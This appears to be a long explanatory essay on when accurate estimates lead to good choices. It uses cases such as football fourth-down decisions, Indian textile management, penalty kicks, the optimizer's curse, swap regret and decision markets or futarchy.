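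The clearest case is a fourth down two yards from the opponent's goal line. A field goal is almost certain to give three points. Trying for a touchdown, worth seven points with the extra kick, succeeds about three times in seven, so it also gives about three points on average. But a failed attempt leaves the opponent two yards from its own goal line, a much worse position than it usually gets from the kickoff after a field goal or touchdown. Romer calculated that trying for the touchdown was the better choice if the chance of success was above 18%, and that it raised the chance of winning the game by about three percentage points. Teams in his sample faced this decision nine times and chose the field goal every time.

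Across the whole field, going for it was better on average on 1,068 fourth downs, and teams kicked on 959 of them. Kicking was better on 1,604, and teams went for it on only 9 of those. In their own half, they went for it on only 7 of the 512 fourth downs where going for it was better on average. Coaches know things that Romer's averages leave out, such as the weather and the state of their players, but that information would have to favor kicking almost every time to explain these choices. Romer also checked 1,338 actual fourth-down attempts from entire games, excluding the last two minutes of each half, and their results were almost the same as he had predicted from third-down plays. He found no sign that a failed attempt hurt a team's play afterward.

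Competition between coaches did not remove the error, partly because the error is small. Romer estimated that better fourth-down choices throughout the game would raise a team's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, or about one extra win every three seasons. Luck alone moves an evenly matched team's record by about two wins in a typical 16-game season, so an owner who hires and fires coaches by their records could hardly notice the improvement.

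The betting odds on these games are much harder to improve on. Bookmakers publish a point spread, the margin by which they expect the favorite to win, and people bet on whether the favorite will do better or worse than that. Bettors usually risk $110 to win $100, so they must be right more than 52.4% of the time to make money. *Testing the efficiency of the National Football League betting market* (Boulier, Stekler and Amundson, 2006) found no conclusive evidence of inefficiency, though the spreads may not have fully allowed for differences between teams' playing surfaces. *A statistical theory of optimal decision-making in sports betting* (Dmochowski, 2023) found that, across more than 5,000 games, spreads captured 86% of the variation in the median result. A one-point error in the spread would usually have been enough for bettors to profit.

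The odds are not perfect. *Underdogs are Man's Best Friend* (2004) covers the five seasons that ended with the 2003 Super Bowl, including all three of Romer's, and reports that simply betting on the weaker team posed a serious challenge to the idea of an efficient market. That is one rule over five seasons, and when people test many simple rules, some will look profitable by luck. Even if the bias was real, bettors could exploit it and so push the spread toward the right number. They could not exploit bad punts, even if they had read Romer's paper, because both teams punted too often and the spread forecast the game they would actually play, with those punts included.

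### How sure the critics of coaches can be

Romer's conclusion has held up better than his exact figures. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023), a review of the field, describes near-universal agreement that coaches were too cautious. It also cites work by Michael Lopez showing that earlier studies may have exaggerated the problem because they used distances rounded to whole yards. A coach can see whether the team needs an inch or a yard, which greatly affects its chance of success.

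Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2023), in *Analytics, have some humility*, asked how far to trust the models that now recommend fourth-down choices. These models estimate the chance of winning from every situation. The data included 229,635 first-down plays, but they came from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same final result. The researchers built 101 artificial histories by drawing games at random from the real one, refitted the model to each, and counted how often its advice stayed the same.

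In one 2023 game, a popular public model strongly recommended going for it on fourth down, with an estimated gain of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal. Brill and colleagues estimated the gain at 1.1 points, and 44% of their refitted models rated the field goal higher. They were confident about the best decision, with at least 83% of the models agreeing, on only 48% of fourth downs from the 2018 to 2022 seasons, and they classed 27% as uncertain. These figures understate the doubt, because refitting the same kind of model cannot reveal errors in its assumptions.

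An observer's confident claim to know a better action is therefore often unjustified, even in a sport with thousands of recorded games. But coaches' bias toward kicking remained even when Brill and colleagues were confident about the better choice. Coaches kicked 91% of the time when the confident recommendation was to kick, but went for it only 49% of the time when the confident recommendation was to go for it.

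Coaches may not have been trying only to win. A failed gamble attracts more blame than a routine punt, so a coach might punt to avoid blame even when it hurts the team's chances. Romer showed how strong such a preference would have to be. With one yard to go, a little inside the range where field goals become difficult, punting gave a team about a 51% chance of winning and going for it gave 53.3%. To be indifferent between the two, a coach would have to weigh a fall in the chance of winning about three times as heavily as an equal rise.

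Romer also proposed a way to tell preference from error. If coaches disliked the risk, their behavior would not change, but if they were miscalculating, better data and analysis would gradually improve it. Change came slowly, and more than four years after Romer first released the paper, Michael Lewis wrote for ESPN about professional football's resistance to it. Teams have since gone for it on fourth down more often, and according to Brill and colleagues their success rate has not fallen. This suggests that error was at least part of the explanation, though the spread of statistical advice may also have made a failed attempt easier to defend.

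### Advice to Indian textile firms

In football, observers can identify a better action, but only by modeling what would have happened. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Does Management Matter?* (2013), tested consultants' advice directly. They recruited 17 textile firms near Mumbai and randomly assigned the firms' plants to a treatment or control group. Consultants spent a month assessing every plant, then stayed four more months at the treatment plants to help managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and keeping track of stock.

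Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the others, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The researchers estimated the added profit at about $300,000 a year per plant, calculating it from production records because the firms did not share reliable accounts. The consultants had named a better policy, as the firms' results showed, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the treated plants would have improved as much without it. The firms were therefore not instrumentally efficient relative to the consultants.

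Many owners had never heard of the practices or did not believe they would increase profits. Competition had not forced owners to adopt them, partly because well-run firms grew slowly. Owners trusted only family members to manage a plant, so a firm's size depended on how many suitable relatives it had. When Bloom and three of the same colleagues returned about nine years later, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the control plants. Seventeen firms in one industry is a small sample, but it is enough to show that large improvements can go unused in ordinary for-profit businesses.

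### Penalty kicks

Some people do choose almost perfectly. In soccer, a penalty kick reaches the goal so fast that the goalkeeper must usually pick a side before seeing where the ball will go. *Professionals Play Minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) analyzed 1,417 penalties. Most kickers have a stronger side. Shots to that side scored 70% of the time if the goalkeeper dove that way and 93% otherwise. Shots to the weaker side scored 58% and 95% of the time, respectively.

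A kicker who always used the stronger side would soon face goalkeepers who always dove there, and would score only 70% of the time. Kickers do best by choosing sides unpredictably, in the right proportions. According to game theory, the scoring rates imply that kickers should shoot to the weaker side 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40% of the time. Goalkeepers should dive to that side 42% of the time, and they did so 42.3% of the time. Even a goalkeeper who knew the kickers' habits and responded perfectly could have lowered the scoring rate only from 79.6% to 79.1%. Romer cites similar findings by other researchers on penalties and tennis serves, and contrasts them with his own.

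Like penalties, fourth downs are common and are decided by highly paid experts, so practice and rewards alone do not explain the difference. A penalty has only two or three options and a clear result within a second, whereas a coach who punts never sees what going for it would have achieved. Penalties also have something close to arbitrage. If a kicker favors one side too much, goalkeepers benefit by diving there more often, which makes the habit less rewarding for the kicker. An opposing coach also benefits from a timid punt, but only has to take the ball, which does not make the next punt look like a mistake.

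## From accurate estimates to good choices

In the examples from business and football, one group of people made the accurate estimates and another made the decisions. A single agent can do both, so its estimates need not go unused. For an agent that acts on its own estimates, there is a short proof that efficient estimates lead to efficient choices.

### A proof in two lines

Suppose the agent estimates how well each of its options would serve its goals, then takes the option with the highest estimate. An option can be a whole policy. Let q(b) be the agent's estimate for option b, and V(b) what b would actually achieve. Let K be everything the observer O knows, including all of the agent's estimates. Assume that even with this knowledge O cannot predict the direction of any error, so E[V(b) | K] = q(b) for every b. If the agent takes option a, then for any other option b:

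q(b) ≤ q(a), because a has the highest estimate, and so

E[V(b) | K] = q(b) ≤ q(a) = E[V(a) | K].

O therefore expects no other option b to do better than a. To prefer b, O would have to believe that the agent had underrated b or overrated a, and O has no reason to believe either.

Philosophers have proved similar results about when to trust an expert. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) looked for the weakest condition under which you would rather let an expert make any decision for you than make it yourself. The condition, which they call total trust, is that whenever you learn that the expert's estimate of some quantity is at least t, your own estimate becomes at least t too.

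Total trust is a reason to hand over a decision before hearing the expert's estimates, but someone who has heard them may still be able to improve on the expert's choice. *Local Trust*, an essay on the same research, describes a weather forecaster, Alice, who is somewhat overconfident. When she gives a 75% chance of rain, you think the chance is 70%. You would still do better letting her decide on bets about rain than deciding without hearing her forecast. But suppose she says 75% and a ticket that pays $1 if it rains costs 72 cents. Alice would buy it, but you know she shouldn't, because you think it is worth only 70 cents. So Alice can be good enough to delegate to without being efficient relative to you once you have heard her forecast.

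### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs four things to be true:

- The agent has considered the rival option. An option the agent never thought of has no estimate, so the proof does not cover it.
- Each estimate is about what would happen if the agent took that option, and not merely about what usually accompanies it (people in hospital die more often than people at home, but seldom because they went to hospital).
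- The estimates are still unbiased after the agent has picked the highest one.
- The agent acts on its estimates. A football coach may know that going for it is better and punt anyway to avoid blame.

The paperclip maker that built beside the port could have estimated the value of every site near the port perfectly but never thought of the railway site. An observer who did think of it could then name a better plan without finding an error in any estimate. For the proof to establish instrumental efficiency, the agent's considered set, meaning all the policies it generates and evaluates, must include everything in the observer's nameable set. Arbital acknowledges that an instrumentally efficient agent must be able to search at least as wide a space of strategies as humans can. The definition of an efficient estimate doesn't guarantee this, because which plans an agent considers depends on its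 search.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also separates the accuracy of an AI's beliefs from its "reach", the acts available to it. In the paper's model, it can make sense to delegate to an AI because it has better options, even if its values differ somewhat from yours. Reach includes acts that the agent could take but may fail to consider. But the model similarly treats judging options well and having good options as different advantages.

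### The trouble with picking the highest estimate

The assumption about bias is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can violate it even when its estimation method is unbiased.

Suppose an agent must choose one of 21 projects. One is certain to earn $1 million. The other twenty will earn nothing, but the agent does not know this, and its estimate for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $1 million. These estimates are right on average, but each has about a 16% chance of exceeding $1 million. The chance that none of the twenty does is 0.84^20, or about 3%. If the agent picks the project with the highest estimate, it therefore picks a worthless one about 97% of the time. On average, it expects to earn $1.87 million but earns about $30,000. An observer who knows how such projects usually turn out can name a better policy, which is to take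 the certain $1 million.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because "right on average" can mean two things. If the agent estimated the same worthless project many times, its errors would average out to zero. The proof instead requires that projects estimated at $1.87 million earn $1.87 million on average, and here they earn nothing. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains that ordinary statistical unbiasedness holds only before anyone has seen the data, so it guarantees nothing about results later selected for being large.

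Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. It is smaller when the options' true values differ, which Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed after correcting an error in their simulations.

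A disappointing choice can still be the best one available. In the example with three worthless options, the agent is too optimistic but loses nothing, because the other options are no better. If an agent starts out knowing equally little about all its options, and its estimates are independent and equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The choice suffers when some estimates are much noisier than others, as with the twenty uncertain projects and the certain one. An agent's estimates can therefore be predictably wrong while its choices are efficient. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of how to correct for selection in experiments, similarly finds that the best correction depends on whether the decision maker wants to estimate the winner's value or avoid choosing the wrong option.

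### Shrinking noisy estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the agent knows about options of that kind. Suppose such projects are worth m on average, their true values vary around m with standard deviation s, and the estimates have errors of standard deviation e. If both variations are normal, the corrected estimate is

m + h(q − m), where h = s² / (s² + e²).

The correction moves each estimate toward the average, and moves noisier estimates further. If m is zero and both s and e are $1 million, h is one half. An estimate of $1.8 million then shrinks to $0.9 million, so the agent takes the certain $1 million instead. An estimate of $2.4 million shrinks to $1.2 million, so the agent takes the risk. If the agent is right about m, s and e, projects with a corrected estimate of $1.2 million are worth that much on average. Picking the highest corrected estimate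 then introduces no bias, and the proof applies.

But the agent may be wrong about how much projects vary. If all twenty uncertain projects are worthless but the agent assumes that s is $1 million, it still picks one of them 37% of the time. If it assumes $3 million, it barely shrinks the estimates and picks a worthless project 94% of the time. An observer with a better idea of how such projects turn out could still correct the agent.

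Companies that test many website changes have the same difficulty. They launch the changes that did best in trials, and the benefits fall short of the trial results. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta (2025) noted that such corrections are sensitive to prior assumptions, arguably more so for selected results. A fuller version by Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) adjusts the amount of shrinkage for each experiment. In simulations and on Meta's own data, this reduced bias more than existing methods did, even when the assumptions were substantially wrong.

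More accurate estimates do not always lead to better choices. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving math problems. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. After the first round, between 4% and 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the setting. When the models reused the same 16 test questions throughout, their final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than their accuracy on other questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

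Shrinkage corrected the estimates well. With 16 questions, the best rewrite's measured advantage over the others in its round was too high by 5.0 points on average, and shrinking it brought the average within 0.6 points of the true value. But when Hu and Tang used a similar correction to decide which rewrites to keep, the models did no better over whole runs than when they kept the highest scorer. One possible reason is that the current instructions had usually won an earlier round partly by luck. Their inflated score was hard to beat, which may already have kept the models from adopting many bad rewrites. Hu and Tang did not isolate this effect.

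### Unbiased on which occasions?

The proof assumed that O knew every estimate and still could not predict an error. This condition is strong, but weaker ones can allow very bad choices. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert who always gives an 80% probability to whichever of two possibilities is false. If each is true half the time, the expert's probability for either one averages 50%, which matches how often it is true, but the expert loses every even-money bet.

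Checking each estimate separately does not solve the problem. Suppose a stallholder can sell either sunhats or ice cream each day, and half of all days are sunny. Sunhats bring in $1,000 on sunny days and nothing on cloudy ones, while ice cream brings in $600 on sunny days and $400 on cloudy ones. The stallholder predicts ice cream sales perfectly but always estimates sunhat sales at $500, which is the correct average, so neither product's estimates look biased. But on cloudy days the stallholder sells sunhats, because $500 is more than $400, and earns nothing. On sunny days the stallholder sells ice cream and earns $600. This averages $300 a day, while selling only sunhats or only ice cream would have averaged $500.

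The error becomes predictable if we look only at the days when the stallholder chose sunhats, because all those days were cloudy. Noarov, Ramalingam and colleagues (2023), in *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making*, show why estimates should be checked separately for each choice in this way. Suppose an agent's estimates for options a and b were both right on average over the occasions when it chose a over b. The agent chose a because its estimate for a was higher each time, so a must have been at least as good as b on average. If this holds for every pair of options, no rule of the form "whenever you would do a, do b instead" can improve the agent's results. Researchers then say that the agent has no swap regret.

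That result covers only an observer who sees nothing but the agent's choices. An observer who knows more may still have a better plan. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who predicts a 20% chance of rain on half of all days and an 80% chance on the rest. If it rains as often as predicted, someone who carries an umbrella only on the 80% days makes the right choice 80% of the time. Another forecaster in the same town predicts a 50% chance every day. This forecast is also correct on average, but someone who relies on it will be right only half the time. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) state more generally that acting on such a forecast is the best policy only among those that use the available evidence through the forecast alone.

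Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, extended the guarantee to better-informed rivals. These rivals are a fixed class C of rules, each of which recommends an action based on the evidence. For every rule in C and every pair of actions a and b, the forecasts must be unbiased over the occasions when the agent chooses a and the rule recommends b. An agent that acts on these forecasts does nearly as well as every rule in C. The same forecasts can serve agents with many different goals, an idea that goes back to *Omnipredictors* (2021).

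The class C corresponds to the nameable set, so this is a proven way to turn good estimates into choices that a given observer cannot improve. But it requires more than ordinary accuracy. Someone must specify C beforehand, and its rules can only choose among actions the agent already has. The forecaster must also learn an outcome each round that determines how well every action would have done, just as whether it rained determines whether an umbrella would have been useful. Someone choosing a factory site, by contrast, can propose one that nobody has listed, and no later event will reveal what it would have earned.

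### A proof that a superintelligence is efficient at everything

A commenter on Arbital tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient, relying mainly on the premise that it predicts its own remaining errors better than people do. If that premise holds, the superintelligence would already have predicted and corrected any error that people can predict.

If the premise means only that the superintelligence predicts its own errors better than humans do overall, it is plausible but too weak for the proof. A doctor who diagnoses better than a student overall may still miss a case that the student catches. The proof works only if the superintelligence can predict every one of its own errors that any human can predict, which is almost what epistemic efficiency means. Including the premise in the definition of "superintelligence" makes the proof valid, but then we need some other reason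 to think that a particular AI meets the definition.

The stronger reading is also false when people have information that the AI lacks. If you have just counted the coins in your pocket and an AI guesses a lower total, you can predict its error, but the AI cannot, however intelligent it is. The argument is more convincing for errors that people find by reasoning from evidence the AI also has, since a sufficiently capable AI could follow the same reasoning.

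Even then, the proof works only for estimates. An agent that knows its estimate is 10% too high can correct it, but an agent that knows its plan falls short may still not know a better one. Suppose an agent must plan a delivery route through a thousand addresses. It can estimate the length of the shortest route quite well from the number of addresses and the area they cover, so it may correctly predict that its own route is about 5% too long. Nobody can improve on that prediction, but to shorten the route the agent must still find a better order for visiting the addresses, and an observer who happens to see one can name a better plan.

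## Using market prices to choose between actions

A share price is a single estimate that already allows for whatever the managers are likely to do. To choose between actions, a board needs a separate estimate for each. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed getting these estimates from a decision market, a set of markets, one for each possible action. He recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that he soon named government by decision market "futarchy". Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, traders would bet on its value under each proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy with the best price.

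One of Hanson's classic examples is whether a board should fire its chief executive. It appears in *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the betting site Manifold's newsletter. The board opens two markets on the company's share price six months from now. In the "fire" market, a trader might pay $90 for a contract that will be worth the price of one share on that date. If the board keeps the chief executive, it cancels the contract and returns the $90. In the "keep" market, traders get their money back if the board fires the chief executive.

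Suppose trading ends with the fire contract at $90 and the keep contract at $84. The board fires the chief executive and refunds everyone in the keep market. If the shares stand at $97 six months later, a trader who paid $90 for a fire contract makes $7. The refunds let traders bet on how the company would do under a new chief executive without also betting on whether it will get one, but they also mean that nobody learns whether $84 was right.

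### When an accurate price gives bad advice

Suppose each of the company's shares is worth $100 if its accounts are sound and $60 if they hide a large loss, and that the two are equally likely. Only the board will see the accounts before it decides whether to fire the chief executive. A new chief executive would add $5 to the value of each share in either case, so the board should fire the present one. Traders expect it to do so 80% of the time if it finds a loss, but only 20% of the time if the accounts are sound.

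A firing would therefore be evidence that the accounts are bad. The fire contract is worth 0.8 × $60 + 0.2 × $100 + $5 = $73, and the keep contract is worth 0.2 × $60 + 0.8 × $100 = $92. Each price is an accurate forecast of the share price if the board takes that action. But a board that used the prices to decide would conclude that firing the chief executive lowers the share price by $19, when it actually raises it by $5.

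Statisticians write P(outcome | action) for the chance of an outcome in the cases where the action happens, and P(outcome | do(action)) for its chance if someone makes the action happen. Bets that are cancelled when the action isn't taken give traders a reason to estimate the first, conditional probability, but someone choosing an action needs the second, causal one. The proof that good estimates lead to good choices assumed that the agent estimates the causal probability.

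Market prices can imply that an outcome is more likely under one action than another even when everyone agrees that the choice has no effect on it. In *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, posted on LessWrong in 2015, American voters use a market to find out whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. There are seven equally likely states of the world. Clinton wins in three and Bush in four, and North Korea attacks in one of Clinton's three and one of Bush's four. Swapping the winners would change nothing, so the risk is 2/7 whoever takes office. But the survival of North Korea's leader affects both the election and the chance of an attack, so the market prices would imply a risk of 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. Voters trying to avoid an attack would therefore choose Bush, even though electing him would not make one less likely.

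The post's remedy was to promise beforehand that the market prices alone would decide. A board's private knowledge, for example, could then not affect its choice, so the choice would reveal nothing about the accounts.

### The two coins

In June 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued that letting prices determine the choice is not enough. In Dynomight's example, an organizer will flip one of two coins, choosing the one whose contracts are more expensive when trading ends. A contract on the flipped coin pays $1 if it lands heads, and buyers of contracts on the other coin get their money back. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Someone who wants heads and must choose now should flip A.

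Suppose the organizer will reveal B's type a day before trading ends, and a trader buys a B contract for 90 cents before then. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to about $1, the organizer will flip B, and the trader will make 10 cents. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organizer will flip A, and the trader will get the 90 cents back. The trader might make money and can't lose any, so B is worth buying at any price below $1. A is worth only 60 cents, because the announcement doesn't change its odds.

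Bolton Bailey ran this market on Manifold, and the newsletter reports that the price of B soon reached about 90 cents. Another user opened additional markets based on the prices of the two coins to try to correct the gap, but it remained. Hanson calculated that if traders expect a 10% chance that the organizer mistakenly flips the worse coin once B's type is known, B is worth (0.59 × 0.9) / (0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.1), or about 93 cents.

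The early prices did no harm in this market because nobody acted on them. Once traders know B's type, they can flip B if it always lands heads and A if it doesn't. This gives about an 84% chance of heads, much higher than flipping either coin at the start.

Dynomight then proposed a version in which the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that trading ends immediately and a 1-in-30 chance that the organizer reveals B's type. Half the time, trading ends first. Because B is priced above A, the organizer then flips B without knowing its type, and it lands heads 59% of the time. The other half of the time, the reveal comes first, and B's buyers either win or get a refund. The fair price of B is 0.59 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or 74 cents, still well above A's 60 cents.

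So this market chooses the worse coin half the time. The loss is one percentage point with these numbers, but it can be much larger. By the same formula, B's fair price stays above A's as long as B has more than about a 43% chance of being the type that always lands heads, so the market could choose a coin with a 43% chance of heads over one with a 60% chance.

### Changing the payouts or the timing

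Dynomight also proved that no payout rule can make every trader bid their true estimate if traders get refunds when the price is too low. In the proof, there is one option, and the organizer takes it only if its final price reaches a fixed cutoff. If the price ends below the cutoff, traders get back exactly what they paid. Otherwise, the payout can depend in any way on what the trader paid, the final price and the outcome.

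Suppose two traders both think there is a 50% chance that a coin's price will reach the cutoff, and an 80% chance that the coin will land heads if it does. They also agree about how high the price might go. If the price falls short, one thinks the coin would have had a 40% chance of heads and the other thinks 10%, so their overall estimates of the chance of heads are 60% and 45%. But both would get a refund in that case, so each contract is worth the same to both of them, and observers can't detect the disagreement from their bids.

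The theorem is about whether prices reveal traders' estimates, not whether the best option has the highest price. A board might not care about an inaccurate price for an option it would reject anyway. Several people have defended decision markets with a related argument. Suppose you think a coin has a 40% chance of heads, and the organizer will flip it only if its price passes 50 cents. If well-informed traders push the price that high, you have reason to raise your estimate. If your own bid pushed it there, you have learned nothing about the coin and should sell. So no trader should push a bad option into first place. This reasoning works best just before trading ends, when no more news can arrive, so it also gives traders a reason to wait until the last moment.

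Hanson accepted that both versions of the coin market give badly biased prices, but called this a minor flaw because organizers can avoid it. The bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and that information then affects the decision. Organizers can prevent this by announcing the time of a decision just before they make it, or by letting people with inside information trade, so that prices already reflect what the decision makers know. Prices for decisions made at random are also free of the bias.

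If nobody knows when the decision will be made, Hanson would hold a new market just before each possible decision time, with waiting as one of the options. In the original coin example, traders could then price A at 60 cents, B at 59 cents and waiting for the announcement at 84 cents, so the organizer would wait.

This answer works for the coins, where everyone knows when news might arrive. It is harder to apply to a board, whose members can learn something new or change their minds right up to the vote. Letting them trade would bring their information into the prices, but it would also give them a financial stake in their own decision.

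The Manifold newsletter defended futarchy by comparing Dynomight's example to gerrymandering, which is a flaw in some elections but not a reason to give up on elections. It argued that the coin market was artificial because traders knew the exact odds, the organizer revealed the answer before trading ended, and a single market controlled its own outcome. Knowing the exact odds matters little, since the bias in the randomly timed version appears over a wide range of odds. The early reveal is not unusual either, since news often arrives between a bet and a decision. The newsletter suggested averaging several markets, or leaving the choice to a council that has pledged to decide only from such markets, but neither change would stop news from arriving before the decision.

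The newsletter also reported a small test in which Manifold's traders played rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. Before each round, Tumbles secretly committed to a move. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the move with the highest price. It won the best-of-seven match 4–3. Someone who picked moves at random would win about half of such matches, so the result is very weak evidence that the prices helped.

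In January 2026 another critic argued that a market in full control can itself create a misleading signal. Suppose a government lets a decision market choose whether to build a bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. National welfare will be 110 in good times and 90 in bad times, which are equally likely, and the bull would lower it by 1 in either case. Traders see such monuments as a sign of good times, and their bids make approval 80% likely in good times and 20% likely in bad ones. Welfare then averages 105 when the government builds the bull and 94 when it doesn't. Traders who price the contracts at those values are forecasting correctly, but their prices lead the government to build a bull that lowers welfare.

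The critic concluded that this would be the usual result of futarchy, because traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the country suffers from the bad policy. But the argument works only if traders learn something new from the approval. If everyone can see the prices just before trading ends, and the decision depends only on those prices, everyone already knows whether the government will build the bull. The argument is stronger when traders submit bids without seeing one another's, or when news about the economy keeps arriving, which is the sequence Hanson warned about.

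### Bets meant to change the decision

Another problem can arise even with good timing and no new information. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to be profitable. The market forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to take part believes solar's chance is 1/3 and agrees with the forecast for wind. The company will pay the expert for improving the forecast for the option it chooses, using a standard scoring rule that makes honest reporting the best strategy in ordinary prediction markets.

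If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind and the expert earns nothing, because the expert improved only the solar forecast. The expert can do better by correcting the solar forecast and also claiming that wind has no chance of a profit. The company then invests in solar, and the expert earns an average of 2/9 of a point for the correction. The company has a 1/3 chance of a profit instead of the 2/5 it could have had. The expert loses nothing by lying about wind because, as *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out, nothing anyone does in a cancelled market affects what they are paid.

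Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first analyzed this problem formally in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). They proved that if the decision maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule can make honest forecasting the best policy for every expert. Chen, Kash and colleagues extended the result in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (2011), proving that payments can make an honest forecast the single best report for every expert if and only if every action has some chance of being taken, whatever the forecasts are.

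To see why, suppose the company has no chance of choosing solar. Two experts who disagree only about solar then expect the same payment from any given report. Any report that is best for one is also best for the other, so telling the truth cannot be uniquely best for both.

If every action has some chance of being chosen, the decision maker can solve the problem by dividing each payment by the probability of the action that was taken. An action with a 5% chance produces a payment only one time in twenty, but the payment is twenty times as large. On average, experts earn what they would have earned from separate prediction markets that all paid out, so they gain nothing by influencing the choice. This guarantee only covers each forecast taken alone, so an expert who takes part several times may still mislead the others early on and profit by correcting them later.

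### What honest prices cost

Suppose the energy company chooses the option with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time, and that each point of score is worth $30,000. The honest expert corrects the solar forecast, so the company usually chooses wind and pays nothing. In the 5% of cases where it chooses solar, the correction would, before any adjustment, earn the expert $20,000 if solar loses money and cost the expert $20,000 if it makes a profit. Dividing by 5% raises both amounts to $400,000. The expert expects solar to lose money two times in three, so an honest expert earns about $6,700 on average.

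An expert who lies still earns about $6,700 on average for the solar correction. But the company now has a 5% chance of choosing wind, and the expert would then pay a large penalty for having said that wind was hopeless. The expected penalty is $9,600, so lying now loses the expert about $2,900 on average.

This honesty costs the company money in two ways. The company deliberately takes the option that looks worse 5% of the time, which costs an average of $100,000 if a profitable investment is worth $30 million more than an unprofitable one. It must also be able to pay the expert $400,000. Lowering the chance of taking the worse option to 1% would cut the first cost to $20,000 but raise the possible payment to $2 million. Chen and colleagues proved that the worst-case payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. They recommend giving each inferior action the smallest probability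 that the budget allows and leaving the rest for the best one. With a budget of $400,000, the smallest probability this company could use is 5%.

They also doubted that anyone would keep such a promise. A manager who has just learned which of two job candidates is better does not want to hire the other one, and experts who expect the manager to back out have no reason to be honest. A board would find it even harder to fire a good chief executive because of a random draw. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) adapts the method to contracts that people can buy and sell, but every action must still have a chance above zero of being chosen.

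Making a few decisions at random without adjusting the payments helps much less. If the government in the bull example decided 5% of cases by tossing a coin, average welfare would be 104.7 with the bull and 94.3 without it, so it would still build the bull if it followed the prices. If the government instead settled bets only when the coin decided, and refunded the rest, traders would price the bull at 99 and no bull at 100, which are the correct causal values.

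Manipulation becomes cheap when bets rarely count. Suppose a government awards 1% of contracts by coin toss and settles bets only on those. For the other 99%, it chooses the bidder with the higher market price 80% of the time. A poor contractor who would earn $1 million from the job can push up its own price and expect to gain $792,000. Its bets count only if it wins a coin toss, which happens 0.5% of the time, so it could lose up to $158 million in that case and still break even on average. Multiplying the payouts by 200 would make its expected loss as large as in an ordinary market, but honest traders would also need enough money to cover the larger bets. A government with a thousand such questions could reduce that burden by announcing that it will settle only one of the markets, chosen at random, so that traders could use the same money to back bets in all of them.

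A decision maker can avoid randomizing by asking for less information. Chen and colleagues showed that the company could ask one expert which option to take, and pay the expert according to how the investment turns out. For instance, an expert who receives a share of the profit, much like a manager paid in shares, wants the company to choose the more profitable option. This works for any decision maker who wants the highest expected value, and for many other kinds of preference. But the company learns only which option to take, not how good each one is, and it loses the market's main advantage, combining what many people know.

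### A market for reactor designs

Arbital's test for whether markets could be instrumentally efficient was whether a market could design a liquid fluoride thorium reactor. A decision market could help with part of this job. If a sponsor lists five designs, traders can bet on how much electricity each would produce per dollar, and the sponsor can build the one with the highest price. But an engineer who thinks of a better sixth design can't bet on it, because the market has no contract for it.

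The sponsor could let anyone add a design to the list. The engineer might then add the sixth design, buy contracts on it while they are cheap, and sell them after other traders see how good it is. That would give people a reason to invent better designs, but the engineer would still have to invent the sixth design, and the prices would only help the sponsor recognize how good it is.

The sponsor also can't list every design. A reactor with only 30 features, each with two possible forms, has more than a billion possible designs, and few of them would attract enough traders to produce a useful price. For prices to reflect traders' honest estimates, the sponsor would also have to give every listed design some chance of being built. With 1,000 designs and a 0.01% chance of building each inferior one, the sponsor would build an inferior reactor about 10% of the time and would have to multiply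 the payouts on those designs by 10,000. Even then, the sponsor would at most find the best of the 1,000, and an observer could still name a better, unlisted design.

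## Search: the space of plans and the plans an observer can name

Forecasters usually start with a known set of possible answers and only have to decide how likely each one is. A company will either fail this year or survive, for example, and a share will sell for some number of dollars. Planners aren't given a list of possible plans. The engineer with the sixth reactor design had to invent it before anyone could estimate its value.

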